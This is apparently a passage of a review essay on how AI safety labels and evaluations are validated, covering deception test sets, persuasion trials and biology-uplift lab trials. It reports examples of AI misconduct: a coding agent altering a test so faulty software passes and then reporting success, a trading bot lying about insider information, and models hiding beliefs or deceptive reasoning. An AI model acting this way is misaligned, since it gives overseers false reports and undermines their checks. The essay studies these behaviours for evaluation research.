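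Mislabelled role-play can reverse the result of a test. Suppose 80 of the 100 transcripts labelled deceptive in a test set are really role-play. A detector that responds to dramatic writing could then score higher than one that responds to real deception.

| | Real deception flagged | Role-play flagged | Apparent detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector of deception | 18 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 22% |
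| Detector of dramatic writing | 2 of 20 | 72 of 80 | 74% |

Whether the label is right can also depend on which model wrote the transcript. One test asked a question, warned that a correct answer would help the user do serious harm, and counted any wrong answer as deceptive. Gemma 3, a small Google model, gave a wrong answer and then told the user that it had done so deliberately, yet the test still counted this as deception. Researchers who borrow a deception test therefore need to read their own model's replies before they trust the labels.

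### Five ways around the problem

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds and find all of them useful but incomplete.

Researchers could label lies instead of deception, where a lie is any statement the model believes to be false. Lies are easier to provoke, and labeling them requires knowing the model's beliefs but not its goals. The Qwen problem therefore remains, and researchers would still have to decide whether a line spoken in character is a lie. Smith and colleagues also argue that a detector of lies would catch every case of strategic deception. That seems too strong, since people can mislead with true statements, and the loan model could have disadvantaged applicants without writing anything false.

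Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning can supply a label. If a model writes that it will mislead the user, there is little doubt about its intent. Smith and colleagues consider this method sound for the models of 2025, which could rarely manage complicated deception without written reasoning. But any deception that a model doesn't write down gets the label "honest". Suppose 50 transcripts are deceptive and the model wrote down its plan in 40 of them. A detector that only searches for written plans would get a perfect score, while one that caught all 50 would appear to raise ten false alarms. Later models may also leave more of their reasoning unwritten, or write it in a form that people can't read.

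A third possibility is to train a model to misbehave, so that researchers know what they put into it. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice has probably learned a reflex and isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. A more promising technique is to train a model on invented documents that treat a certain claim as true, in the hope that it will come to believe the claim and can then lie about it. Researchers still have to check that the belief took hold, and Smith and colleagues cite work showing that it sometimes doesn't, especially when the claim is implausible. Asking the model about the belief won't help if it has also learned to hide it. A partial solution is to choose beliefs that have effects on other behavior. For example, a model that secretly believes its user is a woman may give different advice.

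Researchers could also collect cases from ordinary use, particularly from AI agents, whose actions can be compared with what they say. If a coding agent changes a test so that faulty software passes and then reports success, its actions contradict its report. However, natural cases have more possible explanations than constructed ones. Training may have rewarded the agent for passing tests by any means, without giving it any intention to deceive people. In 2025, Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible that models did not yet deceive strategically in such settings.

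This approach is still the most useful for a company because it allows a narrower constraint, such as a rule that an agent must not report success on a test it has altered. The label then comes from the log of the agent's actions, and nobody has to decide what the agent believed.

Finally, a detector developed on simple cases might also work on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues object that nobody can check whether it does without a set of confirmed strategic cases, though they don't claim that it will fail. A company would want that check done before it halted a release because of a detector's warning.

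Their argument is convincing about single transcripts, but it leaves room for labels based on experiments. In one well-known test, a model acting as a trading bot makes an illegal trade on an insider tip, and its manager asks whether it had inside information. Researchers could rerun the conversation many times and vary whether the manager has already seen the tip. If the bot denied having inside information only when the manager seemed not to know, that would be good evidence that the denial was strategic. The experiment wouldn't rule out role-play, since a character in a story can be strategic too, and labelling one behaviour would take dozens of runs.

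### Measuring the outcome

The other way to avoid relying on opinions is to measure the harm. Criterion validity is how closely a measurement tracks a separate outcome it ought to reflect or predict. An aptitude test for pilots has it if people with high scores later fly more safely. Labels for chatbot replies have it if the replies labelled harmful lead to more harm than the others. Thomas and colleagues raised this kind of question when they asked whether labels for good tutoring predict that students learn more.

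Comparing users after the fact isn't enough to show that a chatbot's replies caused harm. People who receive alarming replies about suicide may have been in more danger to begin with, so they could fare worse even if the replies had no effect. A randomised trial deals with this by assigning people by chance to use a chatbot or not. Researchers have run several such trials on persuasion and on laboratory work.

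### Opinions and actions

Studies of AI persuasion usually ask people to rate their agreement with a claim before and after a conversation. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these ratings predict what people do. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, AI models tried to persuade participants to sign a real petition, which meant entering their name and email address on a separate website. Persuasion raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other, compared with a control group that talked to an AI about something neutral.

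The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the other experiment. A company that used people's stated opinions to choose its least manipulative model could therefore choose the wrong one.

These correlations are imprecise because each is based on only a few conditions. The approximate 95 percent intervals are −0.47 to 0.55 for the 15 combinations and −0.60 to 0.79 for the eight strategies. The strategies raised signing by similar amounts, between 16.2 and 23.7 points, so random error accounts for much of the variation between them and probably pulled the correlations toward zero. The data are stronger evidence against a near-perfect match than for the absence of any relationship.

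Other results from the experiments make a real gap more plausible. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best of the eight strategies at changing opinions but the worst at gaining signatures. Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the cause, while signing rose mostly among people who did. An agreement rating can easily miss the effect on supporters, who already agree and only need prompting to act.

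Many of the same researchers then compared AI with professional fundraisers in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Each participant received a £1 bonus and, after a text conversation, could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Some participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 and others to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence.

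In this case the ratings and the outcome agreed. Participants rated Claude above the canvassers on all 14 questions about how the conversation had affected them. The researchers acknowledge that such uniform results may mostly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced. The ratings are therefore weak evidence of which techniques worked.

Participants' ratings were far worse at detecting inaccuracy. In the same project's conversations about political issues, an automated fact-checker estimated the share of each persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Those estimates correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. The fact-checker surely makes mistakes, but unless it is nearly useless, a company that relied on users to report misinformation would learn almost nothing from their reports.

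The result of an outcome trial also depends on when researchers measure it. About four and a half months later, they gave participants another £1 and asked again. Those who had talked to Claude now gave only 1.4 pence more than those who had talked to canvassers, with a 95 percent interval from 2.2 pence less to 5.0 pence more. The setting matters too, because these participants were paid for their attention. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in which covert persuasion over a longer period had little effect. The donations show that a model can change behaviour, but giving to a children's charity is not a harm, so somebody still has to judge when a change in behaviour is bad.

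### Novices in the laboratory

AI developers worry that chatbots could help untrained people make biological weapons. The cheapest way to study this is to give people written questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had 57 novices work on eight sets of biology problems, either with LLMs or with only the internet. Access to LLMs made them 4.16 times as accurate. Experts had also answered four of the sets, and the novices with LLMs did better than the experts on three of them.

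*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) measured what people could do in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked on tasks that model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus common in gene therapy instead of a dangerous one. Half had only the internet, and the others also had the leading LLMs with their safety classifiers switched off. Success depended on measurements such as the share of living cells in a sample, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

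Four of the 77 participants with LLMs completed all three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6 percent). Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 forecasters to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports the median forecasts. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions.

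| | Success without LLMs | Success with LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work but made the least accurate forecasts, though there were only 17 of them, so the differences between the groups of forecasters are uncertain. Their biggest mistake was to overestimate novices in general. They expected 30 percent to succeed without AI, perhaps because experts forget how hard basic laboratory skills are to learn.

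It is less clear that the forecasters were wrong about the effect of AI. Four of the 77 people with LLMs succeeded, so the true success rate with LLMs is plausibly between about 1 and 13 percent, which excludes all three forecasts. But the 95 percent interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so LLMs might have cut success by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for far higher success rates, and they calculate that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

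LLMs looked more helpful when the researchers measured partial progress. People with LLMs were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 68.8 percent of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of people without LLMs. In an analysis added after seeing the results, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

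That range lies entirely below the range of 2.63 to 6.87 for the written problems, but the two ratios measure different things. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing such estimates directly and recommends measuring information-finding, planning, troubleshooting and physical work separately. The trials do support the weaker conclusion that a large gain on written problems is not enough to predict a large gain at the bench.

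Hong and colleagues suggest that novices can't tell when an LLM is wrong and that some laboratory skills are hard to learn from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) later analyzed the participants' conversations and found that the LLMs of mid-2025 often gave incorrect advice and that models from 2026 were more accurate. If bad advice was a major cause of the trial's result, that result may already be out of date.

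Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, however, describes internal studies from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* in which novices with an LLM succeeded at hard laboratory tasks. These studies show that novices with an LLM can succeed, but measuring the LLM's contribution requires knowing how many similar people would have succeeded without one.

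### When experts predict suicide

Unlike the virologists, who were forecasting an unfamiliar experiment, clinicians assess suicide risk as part of their normal work. Even so, a meta-analysis cited in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* found that their judgment predicted suicide only marginally better than chance.

Suppose clinicians classify 3,000 of 10,000 patients as high-risk, and 10 of the 10,000 attempt suicide in the following year. A random selection of 3,000 patients would include three of those ten on average. Clinicians who did slightly better than chance might include four, and the other 2,996 people in the high-risk group would make no attempt.

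Clinicians can agree about risk without being able to predict it. The raters in *Beyond the Flag*, for example, agreed closely about how suicidal the writers of online posts seemed. This shows that they read the posts in the same way, but only a follow-up of the writers could show whether those they rated most at risk were the ones who later harmed themselves.

Comparing clinicians' predictions with outcomes can also be unfair to the clinicians, because they usually intervene when they recognize that a patient is in danger. If the treatment works, the patient survives and a correct warning counts as a false alarm. Predicting what a person will do over a year is also harder than recognizing that a reply encourages suicide. The meta-analysis is therefore a reason to doubt labels that predict harm, such as "this reply makes an attempt more likely", but it is much weaker evidence against labels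 that describe what a reply contains.

### What trials can't measure

Severe harms are usually too rare to study in a trial. Suppose one user in 10,000 comes to serious harm with the current filter, and a new filter would halve that rate. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, a company would need about 470,000 users in each group. It would also have to leave one group with a filter it suspected was worse, and wait long enough for the harm to occur.

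No ethics board would let researchers provoke such harms on purpose, so they measure substitutes, such as a £1 donation or a harmless virus. These substitutes also need validating. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to imagine a repeat of the laboratory trial in which LLMs raised success from 5 to 25 percent. The median forecast for the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. The forecasters thus expected a fivefold effect in the laboratory to only about double the risk of an outbreak, and nobody can run a trial to check this.

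A trial also measures the average effect of a whole system, so it doesn't supply labels for individual replies. Claude raised donations by 21.3 pence, for example, but we can't tell from that result which sentences did it. A company that wants to check its labels against outcomes has to test several versions of its chatbot and see whether the versions with more replies labelled harmful also do more harm. The petition experiments did essentially this for opinion ratings, but 15 versions were too few for a precise answer.

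Finally, models change faster than researchers can run trials. The laboratory trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, according to one of its researchers in an account for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Four frontier models came out during the trial. Participants got GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week, so the result mostly concerns older models. Other trials have the same problem. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes one with 157 participants that ended in January 2026, and every model it names is now more than a year old.

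The METR post proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that companies can apply to every new model. This would suit rating-based labels too, since a company could learn from each trial whether its labels had tracked the outcome. Between trials, the company would rely on labels last checked against older models. According to the post, that risk is acceptable only if the company can tighten a model's safeguards after release, which it can't do once it has published the model's weights.
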